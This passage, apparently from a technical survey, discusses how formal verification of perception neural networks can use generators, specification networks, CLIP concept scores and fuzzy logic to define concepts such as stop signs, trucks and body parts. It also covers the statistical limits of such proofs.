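Something like this happened in the taxiing study, where Katz and colleagues trained two simplified generators and one appeared to draw only views from between the centreline dashes. GAN generators commonly fail this way, producing only a few kinds of picture that the discriminator classifies as real. A proof using that generator would have been mathematically valid but would not have covered views in which a dash is visible.

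They detected the problem by measuring what the generators missed. For each training picture, they found the closest picture the generator could draw for the same position and heading. On their scale, a distance of 1 equals changing one pixel from black to white. A generator's *recall* is the share of training pictures that are within a chosen distance of their closest match, and the better generator had clearly higher recall. In its worst miss, the runway's edge line was at a slightly different angle.

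Wong and Kolter have a similar requirement for learned changes. For a picture x and a real altered version x̃, the set S(x) must contain some x′ with

d(x′, x̃) ≤ δ,

where d is a measure of distance between pictures. They prove that a generator of their type satisfies this with a small δ wherever it has achieved its training objective well enough. On unseen test pictures, the average error was 0.005 for image damage and 0.006 for lighting. A region defined by a distance in pixels has no such error, because it contains every picture within that distance by definition.

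Even a small error means that the proof doesn't strictly cover the real picture. One remedy is to verify the network on every image within δ of an image that g can generate. The proof then covers every real image, provided each one lies that close to a generated image of the same scene. Katz and colleagues propose a step in this direction for future work, combining their generator with pixel noise. But if δ has to be large, the region may include pictures that no longer show the right thing, the same problem as with large values of ε.

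The claim that every real image lies within δ also remains unproved, since people can check it only on pictures they have. Suppose that 10,000 new camera frames, chosen at random, all pass. At 95% confidence, the true rate of frames outside δ could be as high as about three in 10,000. A camera that records 30 frames a second could produce one about every two minutes at that rate. This may be acceptable, but it is a statistical estimate, and the proof was supposed to improve on such estimates.

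The estimate holds only for the conditions in which the frames were taken. Katz and colleagues measured recall on images from a flight simulator, so even perfect recall would have shown only that one artificial source of images matched another. Girard-Satabin and colleagues say that simulated images must look realistic and cover a wide enough range of situations, but they offer no formal test of either requirement. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) finds no established method for mathematically modelling the range of real images a system might encounter.

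### Images that do not match their description

The generator may also draw something other than what s describes. If it draws a fox when s describes a cat, the specification requires the network to classify the fox as a cat.

One driving rule in the study by Mozumder and colleagues required the car to accelerate at a green light if no vehicle was within 10 metres ahead in its lane. The network failed to accelerate on about 11% of the generated pictures. The researchers looked at 30 of these, and every one showed a vehicle within 10 metres. The generator had drawn the wrong scene, so the network may have been right not to accelerate. The researchers suspected that the generator hadn't learned the exact distance, so they removed training pictures with vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead. After that, only one picture in 1,000 led to a failure, and it also showed the wrong scene.

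People notice such mistakes because a failed test gives them a picture to look at. A mismatch that makes a proof succeed is harder to notice. Suppose a generator draws a car at 8 metres when the distance in s is 10 metres, and the perception module overestimates every distance by 2 metres. The two errors cancel, so the verifier proves that p(g(s)) = s. On the road, the module reports a car 8 metres away as 10 metres away. Errors are unlikely to cancel exactly, but two networks trained on the same mislabelled pictures could well share a mistake.

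Katz and colleagues found that their generator often produced visibly flawed pictures when the latent variables were near the ends of their range. They therefore limited the variables to between −0.8 and 0.8, which reduced recall only slightly. This was sensible, but narrowing the range excludes some of the real pictures along with the flawed ones.

To check that pictures match their descriptions, a person or a classifier has to identify what the pictures show. Mozumder and colleagues had people review 300 pictures that had led to failures, and the reviewers disagreed about whether the picture fitted the precondition in only 1.7% of cases. To check more pictures, the researchers trained a separate classifier for each glossary term, with an average accuracy of 94.5%. According to the classifiers, 91.9% of the generated pictures of digits, faces and driving scenes fitted their preconditions.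 The classifiers were probably wrong about some of the remaining 8.1%, since many of the rejected pictures looked correct to a person.

A verifier can also check the match for whole ranges of descriptions. Kaulen and colleagues describe a group of competition problems in which a generator draws a car at a requested distance and four other numbers vary the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier must prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance throughout a small range of inputs. Such a proof covers far more pictures than people could examine, but it shows only that the two networks are consistent with each other. The proof still succeeds if the second network has the same errors in distance as the generator.

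## Can a second neural network serve as the definition?

A generator defines "stop sign" only for the pictures it can draw. A network that recognises stop signs gives an answer for every picture of the right size, so Xie and colleagues propose putting one into the specification itself. They call it a *specification network*. In this section, g stands for such a network, which takes a picture and answers "yes" or "no", and no longer for a generator. If f is the network that drives the car and can answer "left", "right", "accelerate" or "decelerate", the rule about stop signs becomes

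for every image x, if g(x) = yes then f(x) = decelerate.

Every symbol in this rule has an exact meaning. A verifier can treat both g and f as formulas over pixel values, so the grounding problem no longer blocks the proof. But logic can't determine whether g outputs "yes" for the pictures that people would call stop signs.

### How a verifier checks the rule

Xie and colleagues write such rules in a small language called NESAL, the Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language. The inspiration was a logic that C. A. R. Hoare published in 1969 for reasoning about programs. A NESAL rule has the form

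{P(x₁, …, xₖ)} y₁ ← h₁(x₁) ∧ … ∧ yₖ ← hₖ(xₖ) {Q(x₁, …, xₖ, y₁, …, yₖ)}

Each h is either the network under verification or a specification network, and each arrow gives a name to a network's output. The rule means that if the inputs satisfy P, then the inputs and outputs together must satisfy Q. The stop-sign rule is

{x₁ = x₂} y₁ ← f(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← g(x₂) {y₂ = yes → y₁ = decelerate}

where → means "implies". The condition x₁ = x₂ gives both networks the same picture. A rule can also use one network twice, so local robustness fits the same form.

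To check the rule, a program translates f and g into formulas and joins them with "and" to a third formula that describes a violation, in which g outputs "yes" and f does not output "decelerate". The rule holds if a solver shows that no pixel values make the combined formula true.

Suppose a picture has two pixel values, a and b, each between 0 and 1. The network g outputs "yes" when a + b ≥ 1.5, and f decelerates when 2a + b ≥ 1.8. Whenever g outputs "yes", a must be at least 0.5 because b can't exceed 1. Adding a to a + b then gives 2a + b ≥ 2, which is above 1.8, so f decelerates and the rule holds. If someone lowers g's threshold to 1.2 so that it misses fewer signs, the proof fails. The picture with a = 0.2 and b = 1 now satisfies g, but 2a + b is only 1.4, so f doesn't decelerate.

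### Digits and German traffic signs

Xie and colleagues built their checker by extending the Marabou verifier to accept several networks in one query, which required no substantial changes to Marabou's core. They tested it on MNIST digits and on photographs of ten types of German traffic sign, which they shrank to 16 by 16 pixels. They ran each task on a laptop processor with a half-hour limit.

In the second of the three rules tested, g is an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to reproduce pictures like those in its training data. It tends to reproduce unfamiliar pictures badly, so a small difference between a picture and its copy suggests that the picture is realistic.

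| Rule | Hidden units in f and g, digits | Result, digits | Hidden units in f and g, signs | Result, signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If g recognises class c, then f answers c | 30 and 30 | Counterexamples, one timeout | 36 and 15 | Proofs |
| If the picture is realistic and f answers c, then f is confident | 10 and 10 | Counterexamples | 10 and 10 | Counterexamples |
| f and g give nearly the same output | 60 and 60 | Counterexamples | 105 and 105 | Counterexamples |

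Xie and colleagues ran 2,200 tasks, repeating each experiment with five sets of networks. Most of the tasks concerned the second rule, because they tried 200 combinations of its two thresholds. Only the first rule on traffic signs produced proofs, in 50 of the 2,200 tasks. They had not trained the networks to obey the rules. The experiments showed that an existing verifier could handle such rules at all, which was their aim.

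The 50 proofs are surprising because they cover every possible 16-by-16 picture, including static. Xie and colleagues believe that the low resolution explains them, but there are two less welcome explanations. They trained a separate f for each type of sign, so an f that gave that type as its answer for every picture would pass. Any f would also pass if g never answered "yes". Xie and colleagues don't report either network's accuracy. Running both on a few hundred labelled signs would rule out these explanations.

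The second rule also shows that a formula can require less than its English version. The English version requires f to classify realistic pictures correctly and with high confidence. The formula only requires f to be confident whenever it answers c, so a network that is confidently wrong satisfies it.

### A detector inside the network

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) had already put a learned detector into a specification. They studied a network that Audi had developed as a backup system. It takes a camera image and returns the next point the car should drive to and the direction the car should face. They wanted to prove rules such as "if the road bends strongly to the right, the network never suggests steering strongly to the left". The second half is easy to write as a condition on the output, but "the road bends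 strongly to the right" has no formula in pixels.

They trained a small detector for it on pictures that people had labelled. The detector reads the values in one of the last layers of Audi's network instead of the picture itself, so the verifier has to consider only the detector and the few layers after that point. It checks whether any values there make the detector output "yes" while the network suggests steering left. If none do, no picture can produce that combination.

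The verifier needs some limit on those values, though. When Cheng and colleagues allowed every possible picture, the verifier always returned counterexamples that experts rejected, such as pictures without texture. So they recorded the values that the training pictures produced and assumed that future values would stay within the same range. If one unit ranged from −0.1 to 0.6 in training, the proof covers only that interval, and a monitor in the car raises a warning whenever the unit leaves it. Intervals alone were often too loose, so they sometimes also recorded the differences between neighbouring units.

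Using data from one stretch of the A9 motorway, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right, as long as the monitor raises no warning. They couldn't prove that it never suggests driving straight on, and suspected a flaw in the network itself.

For some properties, they couldn't train a working detector. Their detector for vehicles in neighbouring lanes did little better than chance. They suggest that the network's last layers had discarded this information because it didn't affect the output. Such a detector can therefore define only concepts that the network still represents at the layer the detector reads.

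Cheng and colleagues first assume that the detector is right about every possible picture, then drop that assumption. They define γ as the probability that a picture shows a right bend that the detector misses. The proof doesn't cover those pictures, so they claim a guarantee only with probability 1 − γ. They also require the network to behave safely on every training picture whose bend the detector misses, which engineers can check by running the network on those pictures.

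A small γ may only mean that the condition is rare. If one frame in 1,000 contains a stop sign, a detector that never reports one has a γ of 0.1%. The guarantee then holds with probability 99.9%, even though the proof places no requirement on the network. The share of real stop signs that the detector misses is a more informative measure.

### What the proof establishes about real stop signs

Suppose that a verifier has proved the stop-sign rule and that g misses 2% of real stop signs. In 1,000 photographs of stop signs, g answers "yes" to about 980, and the proof guarantees that f decelerates for all of those. It doesn't cover the other 20. The car may still decelerate for some or all of them, so

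share of stop signs for which f fails to decelerate ≤ share of stop signs that g misses.

Here the limit is 2%. It requires no assumption about how f and g came to make their mistakes.

No proof can supply the 2%, however, so somebody has to measure it. Suppose g recognises all 3,000 stop signs in a test. If its true miss rate were 0.1%, the chance of this result would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The test therefore gives 95% confidence that g misses at most about 0.1% of stop signs, and the same limit applies to f. If g had missed 60 of the 3,000, the limit would be about 2.5%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million signs without a miss.

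The calculation assumes independent trials. A camera recording 30 frames a second collects 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, but those frames may show only a handful of signs. The limit also applies only to the conditions in which the test pictures were taken. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained on German traffic signs that classified 96% of German signs correctly, but 88% of Belgian signs and 82% of Chinese ones, counting only the types of sign that Germany also has. If g lost accuracy in the same way, the proof about f would remain valid in Belgium, but the limit on failures would be several times higher.

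One could also test f directly on the same 3,000 photographs. If f decelerated for all of them, the 0.1% limit would follow without g or a verifier, so the proof adds little to this limit for a single network and a single test.

The advantage of a fixed g appears when f is retrained repeatedly. A carmaker that retrains f every month can't keep testing it on the same photographs, because its engineers will gradually adjust the network to them. With a fixed g, people measure g's miss rate once, and that rate limits how often any later version of f that passes verification can miss a sign. The proof also gives some protection against attackers, because anyone who alters a picture of a stop sign to make f drive on must also make g miss the sign in the same picture.

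Engineers can reduce g's misses by lowering the threshold at which it answers "yes". But g then accepts more things that aren't stop signs, such as red shop signs, and the rule requires f to decelerate for those too. As in the example with two pixels, the verifier may then reject an f that drives well.

### Who specifies the specification network?

Proving that g recognises stop signs would require a definition of "stop sign", and g is used because there isn't one. Researchers who put learned networks into specifications accept this. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, which uses a generator rather than a recogniser, describes an obvious limitation: the guarantee can only be as good as the network in the specification.

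Adding a third network doesn't help. Suppose a verifier proves that g outputs "yes" whenever the third network does. Then g misses no more stop signs than the third network, and f fails on no more than g misses. The limit on f's failures now depends on the third network's miss rate, which somebody still has to measure. However many networks are added, people must eventually look at pictures and say what they show.

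The usual reply is that g has an easier job than f, because g has to recognise one kind of object while f has to steer, brake and accelerate. People can also test g more thoroughly, since anyone can label a photograph "stop sign" or "no stop sign", but judging a steering command may take an expert. This reply is reasonable for a car but weaker for a classifier that only recognises cats, because g then has the same job as f.

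Xie and colleagues suggest that developers could train their own specification networks, researchers and companies could share them in public collections, or regulators and testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could issue them as references. A regulator's network would work somewhat like an official measure, since every carmaker would have to satisfy the same g. The regulator could also spend far more on testing it than any single company would.

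An official g would still differ from an official metre, because people can see what a metre includes but can't see the limits of what a network accepts. Publishing g would also let a carmaker build it into the car's software and program the car to decelerate whenever g outputs "yes". The proof would then be trivial, and the car would not have to respond to any sign that g misses. The regulator might not mind if g is good enough, but g would no longer be an independent check.

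Daniel Neider, one of NESAL's inventors, later co-wrote a research agenda with thirteen others (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026). *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* warns against treating "uncertain neural predictions as unquestionable symbolic facts". It recommends that a component that reports a pedestrian also give its evidence, its uncertainty and the conditions under which people can rely on it, and that it report "unknown" when those conditions fail. The NESAL rule treats g's "yes" as a fact. A more cautious version could use g's score instead, but somebody would still have to establish how often g is right at a given score.

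### Mistakes that both networks make

The verifier can catch a mistake in f only if g doesn't make the same mistake. Suppose f misses stop signs that are half covered by snow. If g recognises them, the verifier can return a snowy sign as a counterexample. If g misses them too, the rule doesn't apply to those signs, and the proof succeeds even though f is wrong about them.

Xie and colleagues consider it crucial to train g on different data from f, and they also recommend giving it a different design. In their experiment with the first rule, both digit networks had three hidden layers of ten units, so the experiment didn't fully follow this advice.

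If the proof succeeds, g misses every stop sign that f fails on, so their mistakes can't be independent unless f makes none. Independence is useful before then because it makes the proof more likely to fail when f is faulty. If f fails on 1% of signs and g independently misses 2%, then g recognises 98% of the signs that f fails on, and each of those is a counterexample. If the two networks learned from the same pictures and share most of their mistakes, there may be few real signs that the verifier can find as counterexamples.

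Networks trained on separate data can still make the same mistakes. For example, two teams might each photograph thousands of signs, but only in summer. A partial check is to collect real signs that earlier versions of f got wrong and count how many g gets right, though this doesn't test conditions that neither team has thought to photograph.

Cheng and colleagues' detector is especially likely to share the mistakes of the network it helps to check, because it relies on most of that network. If glare hides a bend from the network's early layers, the detector can't find the bend either. Testing the detector on labelled pictures with glare would reveal its misses. Geng and colleagues' activation patterns have a similar weakness, since they record how the network under verification responds to its training pictures.

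### Pictures of nothing

A specification network g also outputs "yes" or "no" for static. If g accepts some patch of static as a stop sign, the rule requires f to decelerate for it, and if f doesn't, the verifier may return the static as a counterexample. The car's response to such an image doesn't matter in practice, because no camera will record it, but these images can prevent a proof even when f obeys the rule on every real photograph.

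Xie and colleagues' autoencoder addresses this. If A(x) is the autoencoder's copy of the picture x, the rule becomes

if g(x) = yes and d(x, A(x)) ≤ ε, then f(x) = decelerate,

where d(x, A(x)) is the largest difference between the picture and its copy at any pixel. They didn't test this exact combination, but they did compare the confidence rule for digits with and without the autoencoder. Without it, the counterexamples were often random noise, and none looked close to a digit from the collection. With it, the two that they show look much more like handwriting. That is useful for finding faults, though two selected pictures don't establish how often the filter works.

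The filter also removes real pictures from the proof. If g misses 2% of stop signs and the autoencoder copies another 3% too badly, the proof may leave out 5% of them. That 3% could well be the dirty, bent or snow-covered signs that most need checking. Raising ε brings them back but also lets in more nonsense. Cheng and colleagues' monitor raises a warning when a picture falls outside the proof, so the car can respond.

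### The cost of checking both networks

Verifying even one network is difficult. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Early solver-based verifiers could handle fewer than 100 units, according to *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024), although current ones can handle far more complex networks.

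A specification network g adds its own units to the problem, and the verifier may have to split on those too. Splitting on 15 units of g could multiply the number of cases by 2^15, or 32,768. Good bounds avoid most of these splits in practice.

The size of the region matters at least as much. In the small region of a local robustness proof, many units stay positive or stay negative throughout. The rule with g covers all of pixel space, where far fewer units have a fixed sign. Even small regions can be hard to verify. The 2026 competition report describes six image classifiers that their developer trained specifically to make robustness proofs easier. The leading verifier had 1,000 seconds for each picture but still ran out of time on 5% of the 60,000 problems, and on 14% for one of the networks.

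Generators have an advantage here because they can take very few inputs. The competition's networks that draw a car and then estimate its distance have up to 68 million parameters but only five input numbers, so the verifier has far fewer dimensions to search than with a specification network, where every pixel can vary. The competition also includes 45 problems about German traffic signs, with networks of about 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters. These problems concern small changes to a few photographs and don't use a second network to define a sign.

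VNN-LIB 2.0 removed one practical obstacle by allowing several networks in one query. Before that, people merged the networks into a single file, but Roy and colleagues point out that the merged file is not the one that runs in the finished product. Users can now also declare that two networks are identical or have the same structure. A verifier can then reuse bounds from one when it analyses the other, which Roy and colleagues say makes verification drastically more efficient.

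Cheng and colleagues' detector takes much less computation to verify because it shares most of its layers with f, the network being verified, but this also makes it more likely to share f's mistakes. Xie and colleagues advise giving the specification network a different structure from f, so a network that follows their advice can't save much computation this way.

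## Can vision-language models connect words to a checkable property?

A specification network recognises one concept and needs labelled pictures of that concept for training. A vision-language model can score how well almost any phrase matches a picture without new training. If a verifier could use those scores, engineers could write rules about "ears" and "wheels" in ordinary words. The model would link those words to pixels, which the hand-written formula for cats did not do.

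### Scoring a phrase against a picture

Much of this research uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has two *encoders*, networks that turn an input into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. One encoder reads images and the other reads text, and in a widely used version both produce 512 numbers. OpenAI trained them on pictures with captions, so that a picture and its own caption get embeddings that point in similar directions. The measure of this is *cosine similarity*:

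cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖),

where ‖a‖ is the length of a. The result is 1 if a and b point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and a photograph of a cat had the embedding (3, 4), which has length 5. If "wheels" had the embedding (1, 0) and "ears" had (0, 1), the photograph would score 3/5 = 0.6 for wheels and 4/5 = 0.8 for ears.

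CLIP can also classify pictures by comparing each one with captions such as "An image of a truck" and choosing the label whose caption scores highest. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024), Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues tried this on RIVAL-10, a collection of 26,000 photographs in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. CLIP classified 98.8% of the test pictures correctly.

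A similarity is a number, but a logical formula needs "true" or "false", so one solution is to set a threshold. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) describes a monitor for an experimental NASA rover that has to follow a path until it reaches a traffic cone. For each picture, the monitor treats "on path" and "cone encountered" as true if the picture's similarity to their captions exceeds 0.4. Nobody can picture a similarity of 0.4, so this threshold is harder to argue about than the 0.06 radians in the aircraft rule, which an engineer can picture.

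### A language for comparing concepts

Mangal and colleagues avoid the threshold by comparing two concepts in the same picture. In their specification language, Con_spec, the basic statement

wheels > ears

is true of a picture that scores higher for "wheels" than for "ears". Another basic statement, predict(truck), is true if the classifier answers "truck". Users can join these with "and", "or" and "not". The rule

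predict(truck) → wheels > ears

requires wheels to be more strongly present than ears whenever the classifier answers "truck". The counterpart for cats is predict(cat) → ears > wheels.

Rules can also run from concepts to labels. The statement hasCon(wheels) is true if "wheels" scores higher than every other concept on a list, which in practice contains only concepts that don't belong in the picture. One example in the study is

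hasCon(metallic) ∧ hasCon(wheels) ∧ ¬hasCon(ears) → predict(truck) ∨ predict(car).

A similar rule for cats would come closer to a definition. People have labelled the RIVAL-10 pictures with 18 attributes, and the ones typical of its cats are ears, coloured eyes and hair. Many dogs have all three, so the rule might be

hasCon(ears) ∧ hasCon(coloured eyes) ∧ hasCon(hairy) ∧ ¬hasCon(long snout) → predict(cat).

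"Whiskers" isn't one of the 18 attributes, but Con_spec would allow a user to add it by writing captions for it.

Mangal and colleagues counted a concept as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training pictures had that label. They expected pictures of a class to score higher on each relevant concept than on each irrelevant one. Trucks have 6 relevant concepts and 12 irrelevant ones, which gives 72 comparisons, and cats have 3 and 15, which gives 45. The ten classes give 522 in total. The only relevant concept for frogs is "wet", so every rule about frogs requires the picture to look more wet than hairy, more wet than metallic, and so on. Anyone can read such a rule and object to it, which is an advantage over a network with millions of numbers.

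Comparisons have a weakness that thresholds don't, because one concept will score higher even when the picture shows neither. A photograph of an empty beach could satisfy "ears > wheels", for example. The rule predict(cat) → ears > wheels also specifies very little of what a cat looks like, and a classifier that calls every dog a cat would probably satisfy it. Mangal and colleagues present such rules as formal explanations, a way to check that a network gives an answer for the right reasons.

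### Leaving CLIP out of the proof

A verifier that used CLIP's scores directly would have to analyze the classifier and CLIP's image encoder together, over every pixel. The same computational demand limited specification networks. Mangal and colleagues use a shortcut to avoid it.

Their classifier, ResNet18, also consists of an encoder, which turns the picture into 512 numbers, and a *head*, which turns those numbers into ten scores. Call the 512 numbers w. Using the training pictures, they fitted an *affine map*

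z = Mw + d,

where M is a table of 512 × 512 numbers and d is a list of 512, so that z comes as close as possible to the embedding that CLIP gives the same picture. They then compute the score for "ears" as the cosine similarity between z and CLIP's text embedding for "ears".

Both the classifier's output and the concept scores now depend on the picture only through w. The verifier can therefore leave out the pixels and both image encoders, and check whether any allowed w makes the head output "truck" while "ears" scores at least as high as "wheels". It then searches over 512 numbers instead of 150,528.

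The remaining calculation is easy too. If q₁ and q₂ are the text embeddings for "wheels" and "ears", then "wheels > ears" means

(z · q₁) / (‖z‖ ‖q₁‖) > (z · q₂) / (‖z‖ ‖q₂‖),

where z · q₁ is the sum in the top line of the cosine formula. The length ‖z‖ appears on both sides and cancels, so the inequality is linear in w. The head of this classifier is linear as well, so the verifier has no bends to split on. A general-purpose solver settled each question within seconds. A head with several layers would need a more powerful verifier.

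The map is good but not exact, accounting for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings of test pictures. CLIP labeled one photograph of a plane "plane", while ResNet18 labeled it "ship". When Mangal and colleagues mapped ResNet18's numbers into CLIP's space, CLIP also labeled the result "ship", so the map had preserved the classifier's mistake. The concept scores therefore describe the picture as the classifier's encoder represents it, much like the detector that Cheng and colleagues attached to Audi's network.

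### What the proofs cover

Most lists of 512 numbers correspond to no meaningful picture, so a proof about all of them would be too much to ask. Mangal and colleagues limit w to a box, with a lowest and highest value for each of the 512 numbers, and tried several ways of choosing it:

- the range of values among all pictures that the classifier labels "truck";
- the range among the pictures that it labels "truck" correctly;
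- narrower ranges, each from a group of truck pictures that activate the network in a similar way, which gave 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars.

Mangal and colleagues tried to prove only comparisons that already held for more than 95% of the training pictures. They also measured how badly a rule could fail within each box. Among the rules for "truck", "rectangular > patterned" came closest to holding, while "wheels > coloured eyes" could fail by much more. Failures were smaller in the narrower boxes, and different boxes satisfied different rules. Three of the narrow boxes satisfied every rule, but each contained only one value of w, so the proof amounted to a test on one picture. They conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, much like local robustness.

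They also tried to verify CLIP itself as a classifier, using boxes around the average embedding for each class. The solver found a counterexample to each of the 37 rules for trucks and each of the 32 for cars, even in the smallest boxes.

A proof about a box carries over to pixel space. If no w in the box breaks the rule, then no picture whose w lies in the box can break it, whether the picture is a photograph or static. But the only way to tell whether a picture's w lies in the box is to run the classifier's encoder on the picture. New photographs may well fall outside the box. If a box comes from 2,000 pictures of trucks, a new picture of the same kind has about one chance in 1,000 of falling outside the range for any given number. If the 512 numbers varied independently, about 40% of new pictures would fall outside at least one range. They don't vary independently, so the true share is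 probably lower, but someone would have to measure it.

Unlike a counterexample to the aircraft rules, a counterexample here may give people nothing to look at. It is a list of 512 numbers, and there may be no picture that produces it. Mangal and colleagues often attributed failures to such noise in the box.

### Does "wheels" mean wheels?

Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs are valid only if CLIP's score for a word matches what people mean by it. They checked this on test pictures. For pictures of trucks, the expected comparisons usually held, except those involving "text".

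However, that check can't distinguish "wheels" from "truck". If CLIP's embedding for "wheels" meant something like "vehicle", it would still score higher than "ears" and "wings" on nearly every picture of a truck. The rule predict(truck) → wheels > ears would then mean only that things the network calls trucks look like vehicles. A better test would use trucks whose wheels are out of view, or a cat sitting on a skateboard. Someone could run this test with RIVAL-10, since people labelled the attributes in each picture and marked where they are.

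The choice of captions also affects what a concept's embedding means. To get the embedding for "ears", Mangal and colleagues averaged about 70 captions built on templates such as "a blurry photo of the …", "a sketch of a …" and "the cartoon …". The embedding therefore reflects drawn ears as well as real ones. This may be right for a photo search but would be wrong for a camera that counts strays, though the list of captions can at least be inspected.

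Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, used the same classifier, concepts and map to diagnose mistakes instead of proving properties. They took pictures that CLIP labelled correctly and ResNet18 didn't. If CLIP's head also mislabelled the mapped output of ResNet18's encoder, they blamed the encoder, and otherwise they blamed ResNet18's head. They attributed about 40% of ordinary mistakes and 90% of attacker-caused mistakes to the encoder.

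This weakens Con_spec as a defence against attackers. If someone alters a picture of a cat so that the encoder produces numbers typical of a truck, the head outputs "truck", and the mapped score for "wheels" will probably be higher than the one for "ears", so the picture satisfies the rule. A fault in the head is easier to catch, because the concept scores can still be right when the output is wrong.

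Hu and colleagues also built a check that runs alongside the classifier. For each new picture, it evaluates all 324 ordered pairs of the 18 concepts and compares the results with those typical of right and wrong answers. It detected ordinary mistakes and attacks with about 80% accuracy.

Recent work has also moved from proofs about regions to checks on particular pictures or videos. *ObjectAlign* (2025) applies a solver to the CLIP embeddings of successive video frames to confirm that an object stays the same. *Prophecy* (2025) extracts rules from CLIP's internal activity that predict when CLIP will classify trucks and cars correctly. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) estimates from images whether a family of formulas holds, and uses past errors to calculate how far to trust the estimates, so its guarantees are statistical.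 *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) builds rules such as "the gripper will not drop the object before it reaches the deposit box" out of distances between embeddings. The paper warns that two embeddings can be close even when the rule depends on the difference between them.

### Finding the beak

Instead of putting the vision-language model inside the formula, one can use it to write an ordinary formula about pixels. Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Talking with Verifiers*, start from sentences such as "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded." No fixed list of pixels can express this, because the beak is in a different place in every photograph. Their program therefore writes a new specification for each photograph x:

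1. A language model extracts the object ("bird beak") and the action ("occlude") from the sentence.
2. Grounding DINO, a detector that accepts any phrase, draws a rectangle around the beak in x.
3. The user approves or rejects the rectangle. If the user rejects it, the program returns "unknown".
4. The program writes the requirement

   for every x′ in B(x, rectangle), f(x′) = f(x),

   where B contains the versions of x with that rectangle masked, and passes it to a standard verifier.

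This is a form of local robustness that allows large changes to the picture, but only in one part of it. The proof is about pixels, and a counterexample is a picture the user can look at.

Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini were good at interpreting written requests about bird photographs and loan applications. They identified the right object in 85% to 98% of cases and the right action in 95% to 100%. Finding the object in the photograph was much harder. Elboher and colleagues tried the detector on strict and lenient settings, each with short and detailed descriptions. It was right in 23% and 38% of cases on the strict setting, and in 55% with either description on the lenient setting. At least one of the four combinations found the object in 83% of cases, but someone still has to recognise which one did.

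The user's approval is therefore essential. If the detector marks a twig instead of the beak, the verifier may correctly prove that hiding the twig doesn't matter, and the user will read this as a result about the beak. One request in the study concerned a "purple thorn" in the lower part of a picture, and the detector marked a purple flower. The user probably meant the flower, but only the user can confirm this.

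The need for human approval also limits the method's scope. A person has to check every photograph, so the specification covers only the checked photographs and their masked versions, rather than all birds.

The sentence requires the bird to be classified *correctly*, but the formula f(x′) = f(x) requires only that the answer stay the same. The classifier in the study recognises 74.6% of the birds. For the others, a proof would show that it gives the same wrong answer when the beak is hidden. Replacing f(x) with the bird's true label would fix this, if the label is known.

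Elboher and colleagues measured the translation steps and show a counterexample for one request, but they don't report how many properties the verifier proved.

### Rules about heads and limbs

The formula for pedestrians failed because nobody could evaluate "leg" or "arm" on pixels. In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) gave such words a meaning without a vision-language model. They attached five very small networks to each of two existing object detectors, one network each for eye, arm, wrist, leg and ankle. Each network reads one of the detector's inner layers and scores every position in the picture from 0 to 1 for its body part. They trained these networks on labelled pictures and left the detectors unchanged.

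Their main rule is that heads and limbs belong to a person. For a position p, it is

BodyPart(p) → there exists a position q such that Person(q) ∧ CloseBy(p, q),

where BodyPart(p) joins the five scores with "or", and Person comes from the detector's ordinary output. The scores aren't simply true or false, so the rule uses fuzzy logic. In one version, if a is the truth value of the first half and b that of the second, the whole rule has the value 1 − a + ab. Suppose the arm network gives a position 0.9 but the detector gives only 0.2 for a person there. The rule then has the value 1 − 0.9 + 0.18 = 0.28, which suggests that the detector has missed somebody.

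On the smaller detector, one alarm setting caught at least 98% of the pictures in which the detector had missed a large part of a person, and about 60% of its alarms were correct. A stricter setting raised the share of correct alarms to at least 95% but caught only about one in ten of those pictures. Fuzzy values worked slightly better than plain true-or-false values.

The small networks located the named body parts only roughly. Schwalbe and colleagues measured how well the regions the networks marked overlapped with the labelled regions, where 1 would be a perfect match. The overlap ranged from 0.06 for ankles to 0.42 for eyes. The labelled regions were approximations, built from single points that people had marked on each body, so the networks' true accuracy may be somewhat higher.

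The method scores one picture at a time, so it proves nothing about pictures it hasn't scored, even though the title includes the word "verification". A low score doesn't always indicate an error, because puppets, for example, also have arms.

### Programs made of visual words

In all these methods, people have to write the rules. Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, generate the rules from examples instead. Their system takes a few pictures that show a concept and a few that don't, often six of each. A vision-language model lists objects, properties and actions that might matter, then describes each picture in those terms. A search program combines the terms using "and", "or", "not" and counting, and keeps the combination that best separates the two groups.

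For one set of pictures, the search found

exists_property(get_objects(image), round),

which is true if the picture contains something round. The same vision-language model, when asked directly for the rule, had proposed one about "abundance". Across five tests and five models, asking directly gave average accuracies of 57% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. The programs raised this to between 65% and 71%.

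Because the programs are readable, people can correct them. One model's programs relied on the colours red and gold, which happened to be common in the positive examples. When Wüst and colleagues removed "red" and "gold" from the vocabulary, accuracy rose by 13 points. More examples also helped. For "carrying a surfboard", a program based on 20 pictures only checked whether someone was holding something. With 100 pictures, the program also required a surfboard and walking.

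This works best for concepts that combine others, such as "a birthday cake with candles". For "cat", the obvious program is `exists_object(get_objects(image), cat)`, which passes the whole question to the vision-language model. A longer program could check for ears, fur and a tail, but it would still rely on the model to recognize each one.

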